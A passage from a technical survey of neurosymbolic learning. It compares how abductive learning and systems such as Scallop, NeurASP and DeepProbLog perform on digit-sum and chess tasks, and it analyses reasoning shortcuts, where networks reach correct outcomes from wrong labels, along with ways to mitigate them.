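Tsamoura and Michael blame abductive learning's poor results on its use of a single explanation, which is more likely to be wrong when there are many. The two chess rows support this, since accuracy fell from 44.3 to 0.3 per cent when the system no longer had information about which cells held a piece. But the 2020 abductive learner also differed in that it hid parts of the network's predictions, tried to fill them in, and trained several times on the same sample.

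NeurASP trains on all models that give the right outcome, so its failures need another explanation. Its result on MATH(5) has a standard deviation of 33.5 points, which is roughly what two runs at about 85 per cent and eight close to zero would produce. This suggests that success depended on the network's random starting weights.

NeuroLog itself provides a cleaner test of using fewer explanations. On the chess task, it reached 73.9 per cent after 1,000 training steps with all explanations and 51.1 per cent with only the closest ones. By the end of training, the figures were 94.1 and 92.7. Restricting the explanations slowed early learning, when the network's predictions were still unreliable, but made little difference to the final result.

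### Later results for abductive learning

Abductive learning has improved a good deal since then. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) compares Scallop with ABLSim, a version of abductive learning that prefers explanations that give similar images the same label. Scallop used all explanations for this test. The figures are the percentage of single images that each network classified correctly after training on sums. The CIFAR tasks replace the ten digits with photographs of ten kinds of object.

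| Training data | Images per sum | Scallop | ABLSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sums, handwritten digits | 3 | 43.47 | 16.05 |
| 100 sums, handwritten digits | 4 | 24.33 | 11.02 |
| all sums, handwritten digits | 3 | 99.07 | 98.85 |
| all sums, handwritten digits | 4 | 99.07 | 98.98 |
| 10,000 sums, CIFAR | 3 | 88.70 | 86.19 |
| 10,000 sums, CIFAR | 4 | 88.83 | 35.64 |
| all sums, CIFAR | 4 | 90.66 | 87.57 |

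The two methods perform almost equally well with plenty of data, but ABLSim falls far behind with little data or more images per sum, presumably because there are too few examples to correct its early mistakes.

Naik and colleagues also propose a compromise between using one explanation and using all of them. If two images look alike to the network, they probably show the same digit, and this can rule out some explanations. For example, a sum of 8 has nine explanations, but if the first image resembles one from a pair that adds up to 2, it probably shows a 0, 1 or 2, which leaves only three. In their tests with 100 sums of three digits, this method removed about a fifth of the explanations and kept the correct one roughly nine times out of ten. Scallop's accuracy rose from 43 to 60 per cent, though results varied widely between runs. With more data the gain disappeared, and on CIFAR accuracy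 sometimes fell slightly.

Hu and colleagues shrink the list of candidates by introducing the rules in stages, starting with a few labels and adding more once the network does better than chance on those. On a task where the only feedback was whether any two chess pieces attack each other, this raised accuracy from 73.75 to 86.79 per cent.

Their results for adding CIFAR digits seem to reverse the ranking from 2020. With one digit per number, abductive learning reached 70.05 per cent, while NeurASP got 10.00 and DeepProbLog 7.55. Guessing among ten labels would give about 10 per cent, so the networks in NeurASP and DeepProbLog had learned nothing. Summing over explanations can't be the reason, because DeepStochLog adds up the probabilities of derivations and reached 70.56 per cent in the same test. Something else must have gone wrong in training those two systems.

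Results on other tasks are mixed. On the Sort task in *Verification Learning* (2025), DeepProbLog scored 96.65 per cent at the smallest size, while two abductive learners scored 10.20 and 29.75. At the largest size, DeepProbLog scored 45.97, while the abductive learners scored 39.35 and 97.28. These results do not establish a general ranking and show only that training on a single explanation is risky when data are scarce.

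### Right outcomes from wrong labels

A network can fit every training outcome and still learn the wrong labels. Suppose every training pair in the running example adds up to 4. A network that labels every image as 2 gets all the sums right, and so does one that swaps 1 and 3. Both have zero loss, as does a network that classifies the digits correctly. Marconato and colleagues call this kind of mislabeling a reasoning shortcut.

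The mistakes show when someone reuses the network. If a new program reads the same two images as a two-digit number, 13 becomes 22 or 31. Marconato and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops the car every time. If an ambulance then uses the network with a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when pedestrians are in the road. The original car's explanations are also wrong, because they report a red light where there is a person.

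A program can contain a shortcut without anyone noticing. In an example by Colamonaco and colleagues, the system has to find and read the digits in a picture, and an empty part of the picture counts as 0. The network therefore can't learn from the sum to tell a 0 from an empty space.

### When outcomes determine the labels

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and what the network is able to represent. If the rules assign a different outcome to every assignment, there can be none. Otherwise, we can count them. Let $\beta(g)$ be the outcome of the true labels $g$, and let $\alpha$ be a way of replacing true labels with predicted ones. Leaving aside any extra terms in the loss, the number of shortcuts is

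$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for all } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1$$

where the 1 stands for the correct reading.

With the digits 1 to 3 again and all nine pairs in the training data, a network that looks at both images together could read each pair as any pair with the same sum. That allows $1 \times 2^2 \times 3^3 \times 2^2 \times 1 = 432$ readings, of which 431 are shortcuts. A network that reads each image separately has no shortcuts. It must read a 1 as 1, because two 1s add up to 2, and the same argument applies to 2 and 3.

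This argument generalises. Marconato and colleagues report a condition for networks that read each input separately. When all the inputs have the same label, the outcome must be different for each label, so two 1s must give a different outcome from two 2s. Addition meets this condition, but the question "are the two digits different?" does not, because the answer is no for two 0s and for two 1s. On that task, half of van Krieken and colleagues' networks swapped 0 and 1. If the condition holds and the data include such same-label inputs, the label error shrinks with the outcome error, but perhaps much more slowly. With two images, the bound on the label error is proportional to the square root of the outcome error.

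Addition can still have shortcuts if the data are too sparse. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with just two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and a network that reads each image separately. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so there are 60 readings that fit. Extra information reduces the number:

| Training labels | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| the two sums | 60 |
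| sums, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
| sums and products | 4 |
| sums, products and which digit is greater | 1 |
| the two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues are wrong to state that sums and products together leave only the correct reading, because a network that swaps 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, gets the same sums and products.

For larger problems, they describe a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether the constraints allow any reading other than the intended one.

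Networks do not always learn the shortcuts available to them. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained ten networks on each of several arithmetic tasks and found 94 cases in which wrong digits gave a correct outcome. All 94 occurred when a product was 0, where one factor must be 0 and the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, every case occurred with 7 instead. Twelve other outcomes were ambiguous in theory but never produced a case. Ordinary, unrelated misreadings would produce about two thirds of the cases, since misreading the other factor leaves the product at 0, so only the remaining third needs another explanation.

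### What mitigation achieves

The most direct remedy is to label some of the digits. This can be expensive, and in the worst case the labels have to cover every combination. In 2025, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed a method that needs only a few labelled examples of each concept. It uses these as prototypes and classifies new inputs by their similarity to them. If the concepts form clearly separate clusters, this method removes as many shortcuts as full labelling does.

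Other methods need no extra labels. One trains the network to reconstruct each image from its predicted label. This penalises a network that labels every image as 2, because it could not then reconstruct a 1 or a 3. But a network that consistently swaps the labels 1 and 3 can still reconstruct the images, so this method does not rule out that shortcut.

Marconato and colleagues list ten strategies for removing shortcuts and report where researchers have tested them. Labelling and prototypes removed all shortcuts on artificial tasks with digits and simple shapes. On real dashcam images, these two and two other strategies failed to do so, and nobody has tested the remaining six there.

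Where shortcuts remain, a network can at least be uncertain about the labels they affect. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) says that the network should ideally give equal probability to all readings that the data can't distinguish. The ensembles and diffusion models that van Krieken and colleagues tested aim for this, and they were usually far better calibrated than DeepProbLog. People can use the uncertainty to decide which labels to check, though it doesn't correct the labels. Marconato and colleagues report that asking for labels where such a network is least certain removes shortcuts with fewer annotations.

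### How shortcuts affect each approach

A classifier trained on labelled digits doesn't have this problem, whichever method connects it to the rules. Changing the method doesn't remove the problem for networks trained on outcomes alone, because summing, searching and thresholding all derive the same outcome once every label is definite. Marconato and colleagues therefore conclude that all these systems share the shortcuts that replace each true label with one definite wrong label.

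The method can still influence which reading a network learns. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in a single matrix. They find that how a system couples its rules to the network is critical for avoiding shortcuts.

Training on one explanation commits the network early, because the system treats the network's reading as certain if it already gives the right outcome, even when the labels are wrong. Summing over all explanations keeps the alternatives open for longer but offers little protection once the network is confident. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a 1 in image 1 and to a 3 in image 2, with 0.05 for each other digit, and the sum is 4. The gradient for the 1 is −0.094 with all explanations and −0.100 with the best one. If the pair is really (3, 1), both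 methods reinforce the mistake almost equally.

Marconato and colleagues note that abductive learning runs a lower risk if it ignores the network's prediction by treating all explanations as equally close to it. The network's predictions then no longer reinforce themselves, but many of the training labels will be wrong.

Thresholding also hides any doubt that a network has learned to express between "pedestrian" and "red light", because argmax discards the margin between them.
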